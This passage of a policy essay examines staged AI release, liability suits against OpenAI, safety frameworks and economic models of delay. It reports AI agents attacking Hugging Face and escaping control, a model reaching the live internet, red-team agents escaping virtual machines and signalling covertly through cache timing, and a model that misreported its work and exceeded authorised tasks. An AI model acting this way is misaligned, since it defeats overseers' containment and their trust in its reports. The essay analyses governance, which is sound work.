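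The complaint also shows how hard it is to use evidence that a developer holds. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though this is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports, and complained that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

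California wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement to each customer. But the court order matters more, because it could impose conditions on testing that OpenAI couldn't later revise on its own. When IBTimes UK reported on the case in mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.

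### Claims that OpenAI rushed its tests

Other suits concern the public release of GPT-4o. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of the model into about a week to launch ahead of Google in May 2024. Seven further suits filed in California that November make a similar allegation. OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death.

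Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General attributes the alleged harms to an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over what ChatGPT had told children and vulnerable adults. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model.

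A company can shorten its tests without being careless. When news reports in 2025 described how much OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A thousand automated trials in a day may reveal more than a month of manual ones. A claimant therefore has to identify a test that the company skipped or cut short and show that the full test would probably have revealed the danger. That may be possible when harm develops over months of conversation, since a one-week test can't include a three-month conversation.

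A published gate would make such a claim easier to prove or refute. If a company had promised to run a particular test before launch, the court could check whether it did.

### Whether published gates bind

Some of those promises now have legal force. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required developers to publish a safety framework and follow it if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a compute threshold. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a breach of the developer's own framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

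These are small sums for a frontier developer. A $1 million fine is 0.05% of the value of a $2 billion launch. A proven breach could cost more indirectly, because claimants in other suits could cite it as evidence that the company fell short of its own standard of care. But somebody has to prove the breach first, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

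Whether staging makes a company answerable for harm depends heavily on how precisely the company has written its promises. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

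| Area | Median score | Score if a company matched the best peer on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance, which bears most on who is answerable. Companies could adopt much of what they lack there from other industries without waiting for better science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. For major steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make a commitment almost impossible to breach.

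Stelling and colleagues scored only what the companies had written, so a company that ignored a detailed document would score better than a careful company with a vague one. They also judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. But the written text is what a company legally has to follow, and it was too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had complied.

The new laws may even encourage companies to make vague promises. They punish a company for breaking a specific promise but largely let it decide how specific to be, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can go further than its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers legal requirements, and can define catastrophic risk differently. That division is sensible if it lets the company experiment with stricter rules, but it may also leave OpenAI's strictest promises outside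 the document a regulator would enforce.

A company can also change its framework. OpenAI's 2025 edition allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions: the company would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

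A decent argument for such a clause is that if criminals can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding OpenAI's protects few people and deprives its customers of a useful tool. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and outsiders can easily check only one of them, the public acknowledgement. Several companies measure risk relative to competitors in some way, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry. If every developer had a clause like OpenAI's, the least careful one would set the minimum standard for the rest.

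Anthropic has revised its commitments more than once. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that the standard no longer required protection against certain sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that level. In February 2026, it dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't have adequate safeguards ready, arguing that pausing while other companies raced ahead wouldn't make the world safer.

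Anthropic relaxed these two commitments as they were becoming hard to keep, which is when an if-then commitment is supposed to hold. Both changes may still have been reasonable, because protecting a model against a company's own engineers is very hard, and a unilateral pause could let a less careful rival take the lead. California's act now requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But nobody has to find the justification convincing, so a company can lawfully lower its standard and then meet the lower one.

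In 2025, Google reported that a Gemini model had set off its early-warning alert for cyberattacks. Google alone had chosen the threshold, and it alone would decide whether the model had crossed it and what to do. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object to one company holding all these roles and want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds. This would stop a company from quietly lowering a threshold, but someone inside the company would still have to decide whether to release the model.

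### A named owner, a recorded challenge and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues begin with that decision. They want each consequential decision to have an identifiable owner whom people can later ask to explain it. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or undo it. Afterwards it would add what happened.

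Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision being approved has to challenge it beforehand. A supervisor would keep the challenger's name confidential so that junior staff could object safely. The public would get a summary, which would name any decision-maker who had overridden a warning.

The named person could become a scapegoat, or could approve only what is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the second risk to surgeons keeping their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. They argue that a review should judge the decision by what its owner knew at the time. Someone who disclosed the evidence and answered the objections in writing would have a good defence even if the release went badly.

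Rosenbacke and colleagues also distinguish an evaluator from a supervisor. An evaluator can examine a system and publish findings, while the supervisor they propose could also halt a training run, a release or the use of agents outside a sandbox. All participating developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no developer paid its own. ITPro mentions no power to halt for the four evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November. Bank supervisors have that power, though Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that it can go unused. The Swiss regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

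A developer could start on its own by publishing who can stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider that disclosure adequate only if it names a person, gives a date and a number that others can measure, and either describes a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation or admits that nobody has done so. OpenAI's release of Astra is a good test because it was the company's first at its highest threshold and OpenAI explained it in unusual detail.

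| Requirement | What OpenAI disclosed about Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | No decision-maker in either announcement | Missing |
| A challenge recorded beforehand | No account of who objected or what changed as a result | Missing |
| A date | A warning on 7 August and a finding on 1 September | Met |
| A number | Many test results, but no count of decisions challenged or changed | Partly met |
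| A tested stop | Real pauses in August, without an outside observer | Partly met |

Under their rule, a missing name is enough to fail. That is a little harsh as a judgment of the power to stop work, which OpenAI had clearly used. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August the company paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. But the people who stopped the work could also restart it.

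OpenAI could easily supply the missing name, because someone there must know who decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough. Without it, a claimant will probably pursue the most visible person, as Florida has done with Altman, whether or not that person made the decision.

The proposal calls for some caution because three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, as they disclose, and they have no trial showing that such review improves decisions. They also accept that a contract with a supervisor would be weakest when it was most needed, because a company facing a very costly stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. They think lasting oversight will need a law.

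### Combining tests with liability

A law could require tests before release, make developers pay for harm afterwards, or do both. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough. Combining mandatory testing with liability came close to the best outcome for society when tests were cheap, even if developers' liability was limited.

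*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a later version of the paper, reaches a different conclusion. It assumes that developers are more optimistic about the risk of harm than the rest of society, and that a regulator can't observe how optimistic each developer is. The best policy in this model is a mandatory trial with a limited number of users, after which the regulator approves or withdraws the system. The model also implies that holding developers liable after harm occurs works only if they and society agree about the risk.

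Suppose each user would pay $100 for a system, and society expects each user to cause $150 of harm to other people. Society should hold the system back for now, because it expects to lose $50 per user. A developer that must pay for all the harm would also hold it back if it shared that estimate. But if the developer expects only $60 of harm, it expects to keep $40 per user and releases the system to everyone. If society was right, the developer will pay for the harm, but only after it has happened.

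A limited trial can be worthwhile even when society expects to lose money on each user. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be $20 or $280 per user, an average of $150. If a trial reveals which it is, the regulator approves the system if the harm is $20, for a gain of $80 per user, and withdraws it if the harm is $280. The information is therefore worth an average of $40 per member of the population.

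In the model, a bigger trial is more likely to reveal the answer, but with diminishing returns. Suppose that a trial with a share *s* of the population succeeds with probability √*s*, and that the trial period and the period after it count equally. The expected net gain per member of the population is

40√s − 50s

This is highest when *s* is 0.16. A trial with 16% of the population has a 40% chance of revealing the answer. It costs $8 per member of the population and brings in $16. The optimistic developer would skip the trial and release the system to everyone, so the regulator has to set the limit. It can do this using only its own estimate of the harm, without finding out what the developer believes.

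A developer can't pay more in damages than it is worth, which strengthens the case for acting before release. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate policies, which could leave victims with less to collect. Liability works better when the developer knows much more than the regulator, the two broadly agree about the risk, and courts can measure the harm and trace it to one model. A partner stage can help courts trace harm, so staging may make liability more useful than it is in their model.

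The model leaves out much of what made the gates of 2026 difficult. It has a single developer with no rival about to launch. It also assumes that a trial's harm grows with the number of users, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before those AI models had any outside users. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a limited release that generates information about risk, though its main purpose was to help defenders.

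The result also depends on whose estimate of harm is right. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so in their model the regulator can't be too pessimistic. On that assumption, the Commerce Department was right to take Fable 5 away from everyone in June as long as it sincerely believed the danger outweighed the benefits, even if Amazon's technique added nothing to what other models could already do.

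## How much time staging costs and what the time buys

Most people can't use the system during a limited trial. Developers say this caution slows them down, and it does, but the use of that time has varied greatly between delays so far. Some of it went to testing, some to repairing safeguards, and some to waiting for officials to decide.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then approved the other workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. On 18 August, OpenAI admitted that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

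Some of the slowdown is permanent. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. If the company had no spare processors, a ten-week project consisting entirely of such work would take twelve weeks. Processors were already scarce enough to make customers wait, even without a gate. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because Astra was using so much capacity.

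The second pause followed the training incident of 20 September, in which a model reached the live internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the model had been searching offline for obscure information and, when that failed, sent 18 requests for help to an outside chatbot. An automatic cut-off failed to trigger, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet, so it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had red-teamed the system again.

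The pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI's review of the research systems found vulnerabilities. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes red-team agents that escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and agents that signalled to each other through the timing of a processor's cache. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found several more vulnerabilities. By November, IT之家 reports, OpenAI had a control room that could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. September's two and a half hours included the time people took to give the order, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

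On 28 September OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes a model that sometimes misreported what it had done, and that went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

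In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how OpenAI had made it. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the cause of the failure. A developer that uses a delay for such training may therefore raise the model's score without fixing the fault.

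In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report citing TechCrunch.

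### Where the time went

| Delay | Length | Main use of the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February to November 2019 | About nine months | Studying misuse and detection | Solaiman and colleagues |
| Mythos-class model, partners before public, April to June 2026 | 63 days | Head start for defenders, building filters | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | 18 days | Waiting for permission, training a new filter | Anthropic |
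| GPT-5.6 preview, June to July 2026 | 13 days | Government tests and waiting for approval | OpenAI and Axios |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning pause, reported in August 2026 | Two weeks | Repairing security and monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's pause from 20 September 2026 | 11 days | Closing a network gap, testing containment | IT之家 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October 2026 | Open-ended when announced | Failed the release standard | Rai |
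| Anthropic's delay to initial training, 2026 | Six weeks | Not tied to an incident | InfoCom |

The lengths of these delays aren't all comparable, because the Fable 5 suspension took a working product away from customers, while OpenAI's pauses stopped research and users may not have noticed them at the time. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to the second pause. A training pause mostly delays later models, by an amount that nobody outside the company can measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure.

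The two delays that depended on the US government total 31 days, slightly more than OpenAI's two training pauses combined, though not all of that time was spent waiting.

Pre-release tests have sometimes had much less time than this. Outside evaluators got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI had reportedly cut its own safety reviews sharply by April 2025. A team that ran 300 trials a week and saw no failures could rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 100 after one week, and above roughly 1 in 260 after 18 days, the length of time Fable 5 was offline. Time at a gate is most useful when testers have access to the model and can still change the decision.

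### What a week of waiting is worth

The value of a delay depends on the harm it avoids each week (*h*), the benefit users forgo each week (*b*), and the number of weeks until people who would misuse the model can get the same ability elsewhere (*L*). For a wait of *W* weeks,

net value = *h* × (the smaller of *W* and *L*) − *b* × *W*

Suppose delaying a release avoids $3 million of harm a week but costs users $1 million a week, and attackers will have an equivalent model in 20 weeks. A 10-week delay produces a net gain of $20 million, and a 20-week delay produces $40 million. After that, waiting avoids no more harm but still costs users $1 million a week, so the gain is gone by week 60. In practice, users lose less once an equivalent model is available because they can switch to it, though the developer may lose more for the same reason.

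The June suspension of Fable 5 looks poor by this measure. Other models could already write the exploit that had alarmed the government, so *L* was zero for that ability. Customers lost access for 18 days, which did almost nothing to hinder attackers.

GPT-6.1 Astra differs because the danger came partly from the model's own behavior. If an agent deletes files it had no permission to touch, a rival's release doesn't make that agent safer. When rivals catch up, the case for delaying a release to stop criminals therefore weakens much more than the case for delaying one to fix a faulty model.

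The weekly harm avoided also depends on whether defenders use the time. If they do nothing during the window, most of the attacks will happen later. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a brief "defender's window" in which AI could give defenders an advantage, and urged governments to use it to fix old problems too, such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch in November, so a longer window would help only if somebody fixed them.

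### When rivals and open weights catch up

Staging can still provide protection after a rival's model reaches the same ability. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its Critical cybersecurity threshold on 1 September, 21 weeks after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced hacking uses, so attackers still couldn't freely use either company's model for them.

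Downloadable weights are harder to contain. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. That is a lag in general ability, and the lag in hacking may be longer, since in July even Kimi K3 was far behind on cybersecurity tests. The exact number of months matters a great deal. This is how it would affect the two windows that opened with Mythos Preview on 7 April:

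| Lag of open-weight models | When attackers could download an equal | Nine-week window for general abilities | Restrictions on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Early July 2026 | Protects throughout | Little use after early July |
| Six months | Early October 2026 | Protects throughout | Protect for about 26 weeks |
| Nine months | Early January 2027 | Protects throughout | Still protect in December |

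The 24-week window that performed best in Landolt and colleagues' game would last 11 weeks longer than a three-month lag. Even after the lag ended, the protection would fade only gradually, because many criminals couldn't afford the processors to run a very large model or wouldn't know how to set one up.

A developer could therefore use a test instead of a date to decide when a window ends. Each month, a red team would remove the safeguards from the best downloadable model, and the developer would run that model on the same hacking tasks as its own. It would relax the restrictions once the two performed about equally well. Waiting for permission also uses up the time before open models catch up. If open models are 13 weeks behind, the 30 days that the June executive order allows for early government access would take about a third of the time available to other defenders.

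Delays may also push customers towards models that no gate covers. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The Record's account of the report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as adopters. The chairs called the adoption a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

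They attributed the trend to low prices, easy customisation and good performance, so a two-week preview in Washington probably explains very little of it. But if switching back really takes years, even a short delay could do lasting harm when it comes while a company is choosing a supplier. That would be a reason to keep gates short for ordinary uses and have long ones only for the few abilities that open models lack.

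### Economic models of slower adoption

Economists disagree about delay largely because they make different assumptions about how society discovers harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage and some of them can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch once

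yearly gain > chance that a disaster is coming × its yearly rate of arrival × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

Suppose a sector would gain $5 billion a year by switching, and being stuck after a disaster would cost it $100 billion. People think there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it has an even chance of striking in the first year (a yearly rate of 0.69). If the sector has a 50% chance of being stuck, the expected loss from being stuck is about $6.9 billion a year, more than the gain from switching, so it should wait. After seven months without a disaster, the 20% has fallen to about 14%, and the sector should switch. If it were certain to be stuck, it should wait about 20 months. With a 25% chance of being stuck, it should switch immediately.

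In the full model, the least dangerous sectors switch to the new technology first, and adoption starts slowly and speeds up. A technology that improves faster should sometimes spread more slowly, because its potential damage grows with its abilities. The version Acemoglu and Lensman published in 2024 limits this to cases where the damage is large. Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Banning it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk falls may help. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 similarly allow most uses but restrict hacking and biology.

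But in this model, people learn at the same speed no matter how few of them use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harm shows up only through use, and more reliably with wider use. Suppose that in each of its model's two periods, full adoption brings $1 billion in benefits and has a 35% chance of causing $3 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1.05 billion per period, which exceeds the benefits, so if society couldn't learn from use, it should not adopt the technology.

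If society can withdraw the technology, it should adopt it everywhere at once. It expects to lose $50 million in the first period but finds out whether the technology is harmful. There is a 65% chance that it is safe and brings $1 billion in the second period, so the expected total, counting both periods equally, is a gain of $600 million. If society can't withdraw it, full adoption loses $50 million in both periods. The best choice is then to start with about 46% of uses and expand if no harm appears, for an expected gain of about $100 million. (Some of the formulas printed in Gans's January 2024 draft contain algebra slips, so these figures come from its underlying payoffs.)

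A hosted model is fairly close to the reversible case, while publishing weights is irreversible. The two kinds of learning also apply to different dangers. OpenAI discovered the spam for dubious medical products only because people used GPT-3, whereas it could test Astra's hacking in a laboratory. Waiting for users to reveal a model's hacking ability could do serious harm, and a red team can find out about that ability first.

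*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a regulator caps how far a firm may scale up the technology in each period, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives from use or with time. This policy gives society the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the firm privately knows or stands to gain. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator has no reason to abandon halfway through. Of these models, this one is the closest to staged release. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that going slowly gives society time to reduce the harm, for example through safety research or new laws.

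Gans is more doubtful about restrictions in a second paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), which compares rules for two competing technologies. In most of the paper's scenarios, making firms pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand, although the result depends on how large the harm is relative to the benefits.

The case for waiting in all these models assumes that someone can set the pace for everyone, which a single developer can't do. If one developer waits while a competitor releases an equally dangerous model, society still suffers much of the damage and the developer that waited loses customers. When Sam Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause in September, Siddiqui thought agreement with competitors might be difficult.

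On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared standards that would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. It wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's own figures, so a competitor would have little reason to pause because of them.

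### Whether accountability speeds adoption

Some people think caution and speed conflict less than they seem to. Hospitals, banks and ministries have to justify their decisions to patients, regulators and courts, so they may adopt a system sooner if they can show who approved it and on what evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that records who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it and what happened "can deploy fast, because it can defend every decision". They point out that surgeons, pilots and auditors all sign for their work, and claim that doing so doesn't slow them down.

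Rosenbacke and colleagues offer no measurements to support this. The analogy with signatures is also weaker than it looks, because a pilot can finish a checklist in minutes, while a safety case for a frontier model may take weeks. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects its safety cases to slow releases but give it more confidence to go ahead. That is a developer's view of the trade-off, and it doesn't show whether a hospital would buy the model any sooner.

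A gate could still get a model to some customers sooner. Suppose it delays a release by four weeks, and a hospital's own review takes 30 weeks with the developer's evidence from the gate and 40 without it. The hospital gets the model six weeks earlier because of the gate, but a customer who would have signed up on the first day gets it four weeks later.

The limited evidence points both ways. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and presumably few of them asked for a decision record. The companies in the House report chose Chinese models for price and performance. But none of these customers is a hospital or a ministry. Gans also cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. This suggests that the prospect of liability can slow an industry, although the study measured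 inventions rather than purchases, and the rules were unsettled at the time. Clear duties might have had a smaller effect.

A direct test would compare how long similar institutions take to approve a model with and without the developer's safety case and decision record. A group of hospitals could record when each model was released, when they approved it for a particular use, and whether the developer had published both documents. To keep differences in price and quality from distorting the result, a developer could give both documents to a randomly chosen half of the hospitals and a standard product description to the rest. The hospitals should also report which models they later withdrew, since a quick approval has little benefit if the model is then withdrawn.

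Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing two other figures for each new generation of models. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose scope it set beforehand. If one team reviews one generation at a time, and each generation takes 12 weeks to build and 16 to check, the team falls four weeks further behind each time. After five generations it is 20 weeks behind, and the company is releasing models well before anyone has finished checking them. Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about this "review debt", the unresolved findings that a company carries into its next model, than about the ratio between the two times.

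A company could manipulate both figures by starting the building clock late or by defining the review so narrowly that the team finishes on time without understanding the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to do the timing, with raw logs and a separate time for each stage of training, and to publish any change in how it measures the time. Even accurate figures wouldn't show that a model was safe, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

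The two time measurements would show how much time checking takes, but they end too early to test the claim about adoption. Testing that claim would also require hospitals, banks and ministries to publish how long after a model's release they approved it for use.

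## How other institutions extend trust by degrees

New drugs, learner drivers, trainee doctors and aircraft designs have gone through gates for decades, long enough for researchers to measure the effects of some of those gates. In each case, an institution grants a little authority, observes the results, and then decides whether to grant more. The institutions differ in what evidence they accept and in who is liable when something goes wrong.

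| | Drugs | New drivers | Trainee doctors | Aircraft makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each step hands over | Permission to treat more people | Driving with a supervisor, then with limits, then freely | One task at a time, with less supervision | Checks on the maker's own designs |
| Evidence | Animal studies, then three phases of trials | Practice, time and driving tests | Observed work with real patients | Tests and analyses against published rules |
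| Who decides | A government agency | A licensing authority | Supervisors and a training committee | A government agency |
| Who answers for harm | Mainly the manufacturer | The driver, usually through an insurer | The doctor, the supervisor or the hospital | Mainly the manufacturer |
| Effect on safety | Stops most candidates, though hurried approvals may be riskier | Fewer crashes at 16, possibly more at 18 | Little direct evidence | No good comparison, but one disastrous failure |
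| Effect on speed | Often more than a decade per drug | Months or years | Years | About five years for the 737 MAX |

### Drug trials

In the United States, a company has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tries a new drug on people. The agency has 30 days to review the animal data and the trial plan, and can stop the trial if the risk to volunteers is unreasonable. FDA's *Step 3* gives these figures for the phases that follow:

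| Phase | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs get through all three phases. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) gathered six decades of published figures and found a somewhat higher success rate of 9 to 20 in 100. They cite estimates that a successful drug takes more than 13 years and up to $6 billion to develop, and that failures account for about three quarters of the cost.

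AI gates reject far fewer candidates than drug trials do. Developers can retrain a model that fails, an option drug makers don't have with a failed molecule, so the lower rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that AI gates are lax.

The larger phases also reveal rarer harms. But even if none of 3,000 participants has a particular side effect, by the 3/*n* rule it could still affect about 1 person in 1,000. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval.

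Until this year, the FDA asked for two large trials by default. In February, two of the agency's leaders announced that one would normally be enough, together with supporting evidence such as a well-understood biological mechanism. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) acknowledge that the second trial reduced the risk of approving a drug that doesn't work. Such a drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of looking beneficial in one trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of looking beneficial in two.

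Whether a second trial is worthwhile depends on how many of the drugs being tested work. Suppose 30 out of 100 work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial, the FDA approves 27 drugs that work and about two that don't. With two trials, it approves 24 that work and almost certainly none that don't. The second trial therefore keeps out two useless drugs but also rejects three useful ones, and it may take years. If only 5 of the 100 work, though, about a third of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless, so a second trial looks much more worthwhile.

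### Early approval and hurried approval

The FDA sometimes approves a drug early because it improves a substitute measure, such as tumour size, on condition that the company later confirms that patients benefit. This resembles a partner stage in AI, since people get access before the evidence is complete.

The results for cancer drugs are mixed. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* followed 46 drug uses to which the FDA granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 19 had not improved survival or quality of life in the confirming trials, and results for another seven weren't available. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that companies had withdrawn ten of the 46 (22%). According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, another nine had received full approval without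 showing either benefit. So when the confirming evidence was disappointing, a drug was about as likely to receive full approval as to be withdrawn. However, the time to withdraw a drug that showed no benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period.

An AI developer that opens a preview "subject to further testing" could run into the same problem. By the time the results arrive, customers rely on the system and the developer earns money from it. If the preview's original terms ended access on a certain date unless the tests succeeded, withdrawal would be the default.

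Deadlines for reviewers create a different problem. In 1992 Congress set target times for the FDA's drug reviews and had drug companies pay fees to fund more staff. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

The deadlines also bunched approvals together. Among urgent drugs, which had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, covered 337 drugs. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of later withdrawal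 for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high as for the rest, and the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 3.27 times as high.

The FDA disputed this work from the start. Its staff couldn't reproduce the 2008 numbers, and its deputy director for drugs pointed out that the vast majority of approvals come at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The remaining approvals are therefore a small and perhaps unusual comparison group. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reran the 2012 analysis after correcting what they considered errors and adding other possible explanations, and found that the link was no longer statistically significant.

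Evidence from several countries adds weight to the worry that deadlines can weaken safety review. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators issued 18.64% of them in December, more than double the average for other months, although the economists knew of no country that formally judged its reviewers on year-end output. Drugs approved just before such informal deadlines had significantly more adverse effects, even after the economists adjusted for disease type and other differences.

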